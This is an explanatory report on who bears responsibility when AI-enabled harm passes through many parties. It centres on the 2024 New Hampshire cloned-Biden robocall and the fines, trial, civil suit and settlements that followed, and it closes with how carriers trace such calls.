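# Assigning responsibility when AI-enabled harm passes through many hands

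## The parties in the chain and the kinds of responsibility

When someone uses artificial intelligence to do harm, or an AI system does harm that nobody wanted, several firms and people have usually played a part. Assigning responsibility means working out which of them caused the harm, which deserve blame, and which must pay or face punishment. Philosophers and lawyers argued about versions of this problem long before AI, mostly over the failures of governments and large companies. AI adds parties to the chain, and many of them never deal with each other directly.

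Telephone fraud is a typical example. A model vendor trains a model that can imitate human voices and sells access to it over the internet. Another firm builds a service on the model, such as a website where customers type in a script and download the audio. An operator, the person or firm that directs an AI system to a particular use, writes a script to be spoken in someone else's voice and chooses whom to call. A phone carrier delivers the call, and the victim answers. Anyone between the person who wants the act done and the person it harms is an intermediary, including the vendor, the firm that built the website and the carrier.

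These parties differ a good deal in what they know and what they can stop. The vendor understands what its model can do and can close an account or block certain voices, but it seldom knows what a recording is for. The website can read the scripts its customers submit. The carrier can see which customer or other carrier handed it the call and can refuse the traffic, but it does not normally listen to the calls. Only the operator knows the whole purpose, and only the operator can prevent the harm simply by not going ahead. The victim hears the call and can hang up, though often too late, and does not know who is really behind the number.

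Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find a similar pattern across AI generally. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job work closest to where the harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own purposes but may not know about defects that someone earlier in the chain has already found. Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who puts the full burden on any one party makes that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This argument is persuasive for a bank whose AI system goes wrong, but much less so for an operator who set out to deceive people.

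### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in modern government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to keep asking what each individual caused and whether they acted willingly. He thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever sits at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

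In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) returned to the subject after the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis. "The profusion of agents obscures the location of agency," he wrote, but he also thought that investigators give up too early. By the usual criteria, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her acts or omissions helped cause it and she acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Whether anyone meets these criteria depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps no individual caused a massive oil spill, but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance also excuses less than it seems to. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would neglect a particular procedure, because some failures are so common that any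 competent manager should plan for them. By the same reasoning, a voice-cloning company would have a weak excuse if it said it had not foreseen a customer impersonating someone.

Thompson concedes that even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the damage may be far greater than the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing named overseers who must monitor the organisation and correct its structure, so that there is someone to blame next time, though he observes that this adds to the number of people involved.

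The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument. Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. In a software company, no one person makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of it runs on hardware whose faults can be hard to tell from faults in the code. She argued that the most obvious causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". In a fraudulent call, for example, the carrier makes the victim's phone ring, but someone several steps back in the chain decided to deceive the victim.

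Nissenbaum also worried about excuses. Developers can pass off errors as inevitable "bugs", and software firms can keep ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for what it does. People can also blame the computer, and she likened this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which has a causal role but no intentions.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, addresses a different problem, though writers on AI sometimes confuse the two. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down the house, she is responsible, because she knew how candles behave and took the risk. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual (an unwritten one, for candles) separates the two cases, because it describes what the device will do and so gives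 the operator control.

This division is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's operators gave no command that caused it. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its design makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the class of cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

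In a problem of many hands, the people involved had control between them, and a patient investigation can establish who controlled which part. In a responsibility gap, even a complete investigation can find nobody who had enough control to be held responsible. The cloned-voice call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 is an example of many hands, because a person chose the message and its audience. AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, could create both problems at once.

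It is disputed whether real gaps are common. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener accepts that AI poses a serious challenge but argues that it produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Matthias leaves room for this view in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly warning of the dangers. Somebody usually had full control over the decision to release an unpredictable machine. Matthias would reply that society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up, so there may have been no safer system to choose. That is true of some uses, but it is hard to believe it is true of all of them.

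### Why algorithmic supply chains make it harder

Thompson's officials worked in organisations, with superiors and files that an investigator could demand. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out that AI increasingly reaches the public through algorithmic supply chains instead. These are sets of separate organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce what an AI system does. Each organisation keeps control of its own component and rents it to the next. In one of their examples, a company repackages Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software and sells it to universities. If the recognition works badly on some groups of students, so does the software, and a university that notices a problem may be unable to tell where it began or how to fix it.

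The chain can also change from one use to the next. Software that detects a face in a video may send the image to a second firm's system to identify the person, and the result may trigger an alert in a third firm's system. If the video had shown no face, neither of the other firms would have been involved. Who was involved may become clear only after the event.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a party can see of the chain. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but it may know nothing about those further away. This undermines a favourite tool of regulators, the risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a system was built and where it is used, because often no single party knows both.

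Some of this blindness is avoidable. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI service providers typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Firms could learn more by adopting "know your customer" rules like those banks follow, although these reveal only a step or two of the chain. Large providers also offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for what happens through it. The provider therefore keeps much of the practical control over the system, while its customer carries the legal risk.

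Legislators can make the mismatch worse. The EU's draft AI Act, as of 2023, would have transferred the legal duties for how an AI system was trained and tested from its provider to any customer who used it for a purpose the provider had not intended. Cobbe and colleagues object that such a customer could never comply, while the company that built the system would have no obligations.

Their argument is mostly conceptual, and there is still little hard evidence on who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) describes the documentation of these relationships as relatively underdeveloped. How often the horizon actually prevents an investigation from succeeding therefore has to be established case by case.

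### Causing a harm, being to blame and being liable

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* starts from four senses that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished: the duties that go with a role, having caused something, being liable for it, and having the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. Three questions matter most for harm that passes through many hands.

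Causing a harm is a matter of fact. A carrier that connects a fraudulent call is among the causes of the harm because the call could not have reached the victim without the connection. Blame also requires fault. Nissenbaum's account, taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through faulty conduct, and a carrier that had no reason for suspicion did nothing faulty. A party is liable when a legal rule allows a court or an agency to punish it or make it pay.

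Legal liability and moral blame do not always fall on the same party. A company may have to pay for an accident that its managers did everything to prevent. A software firm may deserve blame for reckless conduct in a place where no statute or precedent covers it. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may choose to hold a party accountable because it can afford to pay, or because it is best able to explain what happened, even if others were more directly at fault.

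Lawyers have several kinds of liability to choose from, and they differ in what a claimant or prosecutor must prove.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care, and so causing harm to someone | A firm leaves its customers' bank details on an open website, and a thief empties an account |
| Strict liability | Liability that needs no proof of carelessness | A manufacturer pays for burns from a defective kettle, however careful its inspectors were |
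| Secondary liability | Liability for one's part in a wrong that someone else committed | A broker sells a list of elderly people's phone numbers to a man he knows to be a swindler |
| Vicarious liability | Liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person | A courier company pays when its driver hits a parked car on his round |
| Regulatory penalty | A sum that a public authority makes a rule-breaker pay, normally to the state | An agency fines a company for making calls without consent |
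| Damages | Money that a court orders one party to pay another for a wrong | A fraudster must repay his victim's losses |
| Criminal guilt | A finding that someone committed a crime, usually with a particular state of mind | A jury convicts a woman who faked a kidnapping call to extort a ransom |

Many lawyers count vicarious liability as a form of secondary liability, but the grounds differ. The broker is liable because he took part, while the courier company is liable because the driver works for it.

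In a long chain, the important difference between liability rules is how much each depends on knowledge. Negligence depends largely on what a party could have foreseen and what precautions it took, so an intermediary with a short accountability horizon can readily argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Strict liability removes that defence, but it makes careful firms pay as well as careless ones. The many hands problem has already prompted calls for strict liability for algorithmic systems, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

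Criminal liability, by contrast, usually depends on a person's state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) sets out the English rule for accessories, who must have assisted or encouraged a crime and must have intended to do so. Even slight help can be enough. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal considered a man who hears that someone plans to kill his wife and replies "oh goody", which would be sufficient encouragement. But a company that unwittingly carries thousands of fraudulent calls may have committed no crime.

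The standard of proof differs too. An American prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant in an ordinary civil suit only has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. A jury can therefore acquit someone, and a civil court can still order that person to pay damages for the same act.

### Two phone statutes and the ruling on AI voices

Two American statutes often come up in cases about synthetic-voice calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 forbids calls to home lines that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's prior consent, with some exceptions. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes similar limits for mobile phones and emergency lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US telephone network, can fine violators, and recipients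 can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times as much if the violation was wilful or knowing.

The Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in 2010, forbids callers to display a false caller ID number (spoofing) if they intend to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Spoofing without such intent is legal, so a doctor may call a patient from her own mobile and display the clinic's number.

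Congress wrote the TCPA long before anyone could clone a voice from a short recording. On 8 February 2024, the FCC's declaratory ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) settled how the commission applies the law to AI-generated voices. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the ruling states that the TCPA's restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". The restrictions apply even if a live person controls the voice during the call and passes it off as his own.

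AI-voice robocalls remain lawful within the limits that already applied to other artificial and prerecorded voices, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). Headlines saying the FCC had made them illegal overstated the change. A pharmacy may still use a synthetic voice to remind a customer who has agreed to such calls that her prescription is ready. The TCPA's ban applies to whoever makes or initiates the call, and the caller ID law applies to whoever causes the false number to appear, but neither statute mentions the company whose model produced the voice.

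## The New Hampshire robocall of 2024 and what happened to each party

At President Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the 2024 primary calendar. Biden did not campaign in the state's Democratic presidential primary on 23 January or put his name on the ballot, but he won on write-in votes, as Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. On the evening of Sunday 21 January, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November.

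Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the robocall. He claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, and one of his clients was Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Kramer also said he had not acted on anyone else's behalf.

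### From the script to the phone calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of what Kramer did, drawing on emails, text messages, subpoenaed records and an interview with him. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a calling platform that dials lists of numbers and plays messages for clients, to make a robocall to about 25,000 numbers on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who was familiar with AI tools. The acquaintance ran it through software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and had sent back two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150 through Venmo.

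The FCC withholds the acquaintance's name, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2024), from the civil suit over the calls, identifies him as Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans. Talesha Saint-Marc, the magistrate judge who wrote the report, dates the script to 19 January, but the email's timestamp supports the FCC's date. She also says that Kramer asked Carpenter as early as November 2023 whether he could clone Biden's voice. That conversation matters more than the script's date because it suggests that Kramer had the idea for about two months. Kramer told investigators that he had asked for the recording only two or three days before the calls. Both accounts could be true, since he could have asked in November whether cloning was possible and ordered the recording later.

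Kramer wrote the script himself. It included a complaint that Republicans were pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in their primary, followed by "What a bunch of malarkey". "Malarkey" is a favourite word of Biden's, and Kramer thought it would get people's attention. The voice then told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This was misleading, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The voice never gave a name, which later helped Kramer at his trial.

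Kramer chose the caller ID just as carefully. He wanted a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he wanted the number to belong to someone connected with the campaign to write in Biden's name. He searched that campaign's federal filings and found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, listed as treasurer. Sullivan knew nothing about the plan. Kramer later said he had picked her partly for her media contacts and knew she would "blow it up".

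He sent Voice Broadcasting a list of voters and the recording, told it to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, and asked it to play the message to both people and answering machines. On Sunday he supplied Sullivan's number as the caller ID. Voice Broadcasting suggested ending the message with a sentence in a different voice, telling listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls, and he agreed. The firm ran the campaign on equipment belonging to an affiliate, Life Corporation, which passed the calls to phone carriers. One of them, Lingo Telecom, was the originating carrier (the company that first puts a call onto the public network) for a large share of the calls.

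The last call went out at 7:12 p.m. By then a man had told Sullivan that he had received a political call from what appeared to be her number. She dismissed it, but by about eight o'clock, while she was out at dinner, she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She went home to try to correct the false message, and on Monday morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office.

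On the same Monday, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh". He later assured Carpenter that nobody could trace the call because the number was false, but investigators traced the calls back through the carriers in about two weeks. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), published on 6 February, named Life Corporation and Walter Monk as the source. The calls had come from them, but neither had devised the message. The public learned of Kramer's part on 23 February, when Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer. Kramer admitted his role within days.

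### How many calls there were

Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls with the message, and the FCC adopted that total. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed to fine Lingo, attributes 3,978 of those calls to Lingo based on Lingo's own call records. If both figures are right, other carriers must have originated the remaining 5,603, but neither FCC order names them.

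On 15 May 2024, shortly before the FCC released the notice, Lingo changed its answer and reported that it had handled 13,235 calls from Life that displayed Sullivan's number. The FCC had no time to check the figure and left it out of its calculations. The figure is hard to reconcile with Life's total, because Lingo cannot have carried more of these calls than Voice Broadcasting made. Life may have undercounted, or Lingo may have counted something else, such as repeated attempts to reach the same number. The FCC still used 9,581 when it fined Kramer four months later.

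A footnote in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) states that the FCC attributed 9,581 calls to Lingo. But 9,581 was the FCC's total for the whole campaign, and the agency attributed fewer than half of those calls to Lingo. None of these figures shows how many voters listened to the message. Kramer himself spoke of sending it to 5,000 people.

### The outcome for each party

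Six people and companies had an identifiable part in making or delivering the call.

| Party | Role | What it knew | Who pursued it, and under which law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Planned the call, wrote the script, chose the voters and the false number | The whole plan | The FCC, under the Truth in Caller ID Act; state prosecutors, under voter suppression and impersonation laws; the League of Women Voters and three voters, under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws | $6 million fine; acquittal on all charges; $22,500 in damages and a nationwide injunction |
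| Paul Carpenter | Made the recording | The script and the planned launch time; Kramer says he did not know its use | Not a defendant in the League's suit or the target of either FCC order | No penalty in those proceedings |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice-cloning software | No finding | Not a defendant in the League's suit or the target of either FCC order | No penalty in those proceedings |
| Voice Broadcasting | Took the order, suggested the opt-out line, ran the calls | The voter list, the caller ID and, it appears, the message | The League and the three voters, under the same four laws | Consent judgment with a compliance plan and no payment |
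| Life Corporation | Supplied equipment and passed the calls to carriers | Disputed | The attorney general, under the state voter suppression law; the League and the three voters, under the same four laws | Cease-and-desist order; same consent judgment |
| Lingo Telecom | Originated at least 3,978 calls and vouched for the number | That Life was its customer, but not whether Life could use the number | The FCC, under its call authentication rules; the League and the three voters, under the same four laws | $1 million settlement with the FCC; League's claims dismissed by agreement |

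The most contentious question is how much the intermediaries knew. In an interview after the scandal broke, Kramer said that neither Carpenter nor the company that sent the calls had known what he was doing. The documents only partly support this. Carpenter had the script, which told people not to vote on Tuesday, and Kramer wrote in his covering email, "We are launching around 6pm on Sunday". Carpenter therefore knew that the recording would be used, though not necessarily that thousands of voters would hear it as a real call from the president. The FCC notes that he reacted with disbelief when Kramer sent him the news story.

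Voice Broadcasting is harder to excuse. It had a voter list whose file name referred to Democratic voters, a recording that sounded like the president, and a client who asked it to display a particular New Hampshire number. It also suggested the message's closing line, which the judge in the civil case, Steven McAuliffe, thought strongly implied that the company was familiar with the message and had noticed that it lacked an opt-out. But he was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and the company's staff never testified in court about what they had understood.

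### How the FCC arrived at $6 million

The FCC proposed the fine in May 2024 and imposed it in September. It fined Kramer for spoofing caller ID with harmful intent, not for cloning Biden's voice, and he would have committed the same offence if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive people and as a reason for a larger penalty.

The calculation started from $1,000 for each unlawful call, the rate that the FCC had used in earlier cases of mass spoofing. It doubled this to $2,000 because it considered the harm substantial and Kramer's conduct both intentional and egregious. It then multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls that its staff had individually checked:

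3,000 calls × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

Staff checked only a sample of the calls because checking them all can take a long time, and the FCC considers that a fine based on a sample can be enough to punish and deter. If it had fined $2,000 for each of the 9,581 calls, the total would have been just over $19 million. Its rules at the time allowed up to $14,067 per violation. The $6 million fine therefore reflects the regulator's choices and does not measure the harm the calls caused.

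Under this statute the FCC had to show only that Kramer meant to deceive, not that any voter had believed the message. Intent was easier to prove than usual because he had explained his choices to investigators at length, telling them, "I don't do anything by accident." He acknowledged receiving the notice of the proposed fine but never answered it, so the FCC finalised the amount without having to rebut a defence. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

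### The criminal trial

New Hampshire prosecutors obtained indictments against Kramer in four counties in May 2024. Saint-Marc's report lists 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. The state later combined the county cases into one trial at Belknap County Superior Court in Laconia, where the jury considered 11 counts of each charge. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to a year in jail.

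Kramer did not deny arranging the calls. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, because political clients were using it more and more and there were few rules. He had made a New Year's resolution to do something about this, and the robocall was to be "my one good deed this year". That account is hard to reconcile with his behaviour straight after the calls. He sent "shhhhhhh" to Carpenter, who had made the recording, and Carpenter said Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Someone staging a public warning would have had little reason to do either. But Kramer did choose a number whose owner he expected to raise the alarm.

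His lawyers also made narrower arguments that did not depend on whether he meant well. They said that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that the voter suppression law therefore did not apply. On the impersonation charges, they pointed out that the message never used Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Prosecutors replied that the calls were an attack on the integrity of the election.

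In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer wrote that the jurors had "apparently" accepted the defence's arguments, and the caution is right because the jury gave no reasons. They may have accepted the points about the statutes, believed his story about a warning, or had a reasonable doubt about his intent. The many hands problem clearly did not cause the acquittal, since the state had found the man who planned the call and he had confessed to it in public. If the defence's legal arguments did persuade the jury, the difficulty was that the legislature had written its offences for ordinary elections with declared candidates, whereas this primary was unusual and Biden was not officially running in it.

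### The judgment against Kramer in the civil suit

By then a separate case had been running for more than a year. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, sued in federal court on 14 March 2024 together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. Their main claim was under a section of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting, or attempting to do so. They also sued under the TCPA and two New Hampshire laws, one requiring recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and the other forbidding callers to misrepresent where a campaign call comes from.

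The three voters each realised the call was fake and voted anyway. This counted against them in September 2024, when Saint-Marc recommended refusing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply until the case was decided. She reasoned that people who had seen through one fake message would probably see through the next. She also thought Kramer was unlikely to try again while he faced indictments and a proposed $6 million fine. But when McAuliffe ruled on the companies' motion to dismiss in March 2025, he held that the statute covers attempts, so a clumsy and unsuccessful effort to suppress someone's vote can still break it.

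Kramer never appeared in the civil suit, so he was treated as having conceded the facts alleged against him, and the plaintiffs could ask for a default judgment. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* of 17 October 2025, Saint-Marc recommended finding him liable on all four claims. He had not dialled the numbers himself, but she considered him vicariously liable under the TCPA because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents.

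Each voter was entitled to statutory damages of $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, or $2,500 in total. Saint-Marc tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully, so the three voters together were due $22,500. To establish his state of mind, she relied on the FCC's findings, which she called persuasive evidence. The fine therefore had some effect on the private lawsuit, whether or not Kramer ever paid it.

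The acquittal did not affect any of this. Saint-Marc explained in a footnote that the civil claims arose under different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. Reversing her earlier view, she now thought Kramer likely to reoffend, given his attitude, and recommended a permanent nationwide injunction. Among other things, it bars him from running deceptive robocall campaigns to frighten voters, using autodialled calls with manipulated recordings of people who have not consented, and displaying false caller IDs on election calls. She rejected the League's broader request for an order that he obey the relevant statutes, because an injunction must tell a person specifically what he may not do. Nobody objected to her report, and McAuliffe (2025), in *Order*, approved it on 20 November.

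The League of Women Voters seems to have overstated the ruling's importance when it called it a "critical precedent". No lawyer argued Kramer's side, and Saint-Marc expressly assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about that. A federal court was willing to treat a cloned-voice call as voter intimidation, but future defendants will still have much to contest.

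### What the phone companies agreed to

The FCC's case against Lingo concerned attestation, a carrier's signed statement of how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to use the number. Lingo had given all 3,978 calls the highest level, although Life had no right to use Sullivan's number. The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had verified, with no increase for bad conduct. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. It also agreed to check its customers and upstream providers (the companies that send it calls) more thoroughly and to follow strict rules on authenticating caller IDs. When Lingo settled, no court had considered the FCC's reading of its own rules, and two of the five commissioners had voiced doubts about that reading.

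On 26 March 2025, Lingo left the League's lawsuit by agreement, and McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life. Those two companies settled soon afterwards, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) of 23 May sets out the terms. They acknowledged that Kramer's call "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of the Voting Rights Act, but did not admit breaking the law themselves. The judgment awards no damages, and each side paid its own legal costs.

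The companies accepted new procedures that a court can enforce through its contempt powers. A client must sign a statement for every caller ID it wants to use, and software must check that the client using the number is the one that signed for it. An employee must then listen to the recorded message before approving the campaign. If the review finds a spoofed number or a threatening message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse future business from the client and alert the authorities.

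The signature these rules require might not have stopped Kramer, since someone willing to use a stranger's phone number could also sign a false statement about it. The employee who listens to the recording would have been more likely to stop him, at least if trained to question why the president's campaign was discouraging his own supporters from voting. But somebody at Voice Broadcasting had apparently already noticed that the message had no opt-out line, and the calls went ahead. The new plan depends on staff checking for deception as well as for missing formalities.

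The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office had also sent Life a cease-and-desist order in February 2024 for violating the same state law on voter suppression. The office reserved the right to take further action against the company, but the criminal case that followed was against Kramer.

### The recording's maker and ElevenLabs

Carpenter was mainly a witness. He gave the FCC his messages and the payment records in response to a subpoena, and he gave a written declaration in the League of Women Voters' lawsuit. The League's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) names Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life as defendants, but not Carpenter or ElevenLabs.

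ElevenLabs appears in the FCC's order against Kramer only as the source of the software. The attorney general's office had said in February 2024 that it could not yet confirm press reports of the company's involvement. By September the FCC was citing, as evidence of that involvement, Carpenter's account to NBC News and an analysis by the voice-security firm Pindrop, which matched the recording to ElevenLabs' speech engine. The FCC made no finding about what the company knew of Carpenter's request or whether it could have blocked the request.

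The FCC and the League had practical reasons to focus on the other parties. The FCC's two cases concerned a false caller ID and a carrier's attestation, and neither Carpenter nor ElevenLabs had anything to do with the number. The League could have tried to argue that they helped cause an unlawful call, but its defendants already included the person who planned the call and the companies that delivered it. These choices did not establish that making the voice was lawful.

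### Where the penalties fell

The FCC penalized parties near the two ends of the chain: the operator who planned the deception and a carrier that vouched for his false number. Between them were the platform that took his order and the affiliate that supplied its equipment, which accepted new duties but were not ordered to pay anything. The FCC's orders do not name the carriers behind the other 5,603 calls. In the proceedings over the call, no court considered whether a person who makes a cloned recording, or a company that sells the means to make it, shares responsibility for its use.

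Even the cases that ended in penalties established little law. Kramer ignored the FCC and the League, so the case for the fine and the damages went unchallenged. Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life all settled before a court decided whether they were liable. The criminal trial was the only proceeding in which a jury heard contested evidence, and the jury acquitted Kramer.

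## How investigators trace a synthetic-voice call to its source

Callers can choose the number that appears on a victim's screen, but investigators can trace a call without it. Phone companies keep records of who handed them each call, partly so that they can bill one another, and a traceback follows those records from the recipient back to the source. Kramer was therefore mistaken when he told Carpenter that nobody could trace the robocall because it displayed a false number.

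Investigators may be able to trace a cloned-voice call through its audio as well as its phone records. The recording may carry acoustic traces of the model that produced it, and the company that runs the model may know which customer made the recording. At first, the phone records in the New Hampshire case led to the man who ordered the calls, and the audio led to the man who made the recording.

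### Following a call from carrier to carrier

In 2019 Congress told the FCC to register a single industry body to trace suspected illegal robocalls. The Industry Traceback Group, a collaboration of phone and cable companies led by the trade association USTelecom, has been that body since 2020. The group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022, since revised) describes how a traceback works.

A trace starts with one suspect call. The tip can come from a phone company, a law enforcement agency, a business that fraudsters are impersonating or a company that screens calls. YouMail, a voicemail service, lets customers flag messages left by robocallers and passes the call details and a copy of the recording to the group, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). The group's staff take the case only if the source is credible, the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the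 case justifies the effort.

Staff then enter the call's details, including its time and the two phone numbers, in an online portal. The portal emails the carrier that delivered the call to the recipient. That carrier searches its records for the company that handed it the call and enters the name, and that company then receives the same request. The search ends when a carrier replies that the call came from its own customer, or when a carrier cannot or will not answer. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) told the FCC that the average traceback took 4.9 of these steps in 2024, down from 5.9 the year before.

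The FCC requires every domestic carrier to respond to a traceback request within 24 hours, whether the request comes from the Industry Traceback Group, law enforcement or the commission itself. According to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Compliance Date Set for 24-Hour Traceback Response and Other Requirements*, the rule took effect on 8 January 2024, 13 days before the New Hampshire calls. Each carrier gets its own 24 hours, so tracing a call through five carriers could take five days even if all of them met the deadline. TransNexus' *Industry Traceback Group analyzes robocall tracebacks* describes a 2022 analysis, from before the deadline applied to every domestic carrier, in which the carriers furthest from the recipient were the slowest to respond.

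Tracing one call can expose a whole campaign. The group completed or attempted 3,606 tracebacks of suspected robocalls in 2024, which it regards as a sample of the millions or billions of such calls that people received. It also traced 1,408 live scam calls. When a traceback succeeds, the originating carrier learns that one of its customers is a problem and often acts before any regulator does. The carrier warned or cut off the caller in 69 per cent of the tracebacks completed in 2024, down from 84 per cent in 2023.

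A completed traceback identifies a carrier's customer, which may be a call centre or a calling platform working for somebody else. Investigators must then ask that customer who its client was, usually with a subpoena. The traceback group normally requires legal process before it gives law enforcement specific customer or call records. It received 330 subpoenas and similar demands in 2024, up from 198.

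When a scam asks the victim to call back, the group can find out who holds the callback number instead of tracing the original call. This method would have failed in New Hampshire, where the message told listeners to call Kathy Sullivan. It would have led investigators to Sullivan rather than to Kramer, who had used her number.

### What the signature on a call contains

Carriers have a second source of evidence, which travels with the call. STIR/SHAKEN (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is a set of technical standards for signing caller ID. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (May 2026) describes how it works. When a carrier puts a call onto an internet-based phone network, it creates a token containing its own name, the number the caller is displaying, the number called, the time, and a grade of A, B or C.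 The carrier signs the token with a private cryptographic key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key.

The receiving carrier uses the public key to check that the token is genuine and unaltered. It can then consider the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. To sign calls, a carrier needs a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers, which confirms the carrier's identity.

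The grade is the attestation level, and each level has its own conditions.

| Attestation | What the signing carrier asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based network; it has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify the customer; and it has established a verified association between the customer and the number | A dentist calls from a number that the carrier assigned to her |
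| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the customer's association with the number | A company displays a number that it got from another carrier, and nobody has checked it |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the originator of the call, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A call arrives from a foreign carrier |

A carrier can verify a customer's right to use a number if, for example, the carrier assigned the number or has seen evidence that the customer has permission to use a number from elsewhere. The FCC held that a general promise from the customer was not enough, and this was the basis of its case against Lingo for giving Kramer's calls an A grade.

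Even a correct attestation is little help in identifying who is behind a call, because it concerns the carrier's direct customer. Lingo's customer was Life, not Kramer. Attestation also doesn't cover the call's audio, so a company that plays a cloned voice from its own number can properly receive an A-level attestation.

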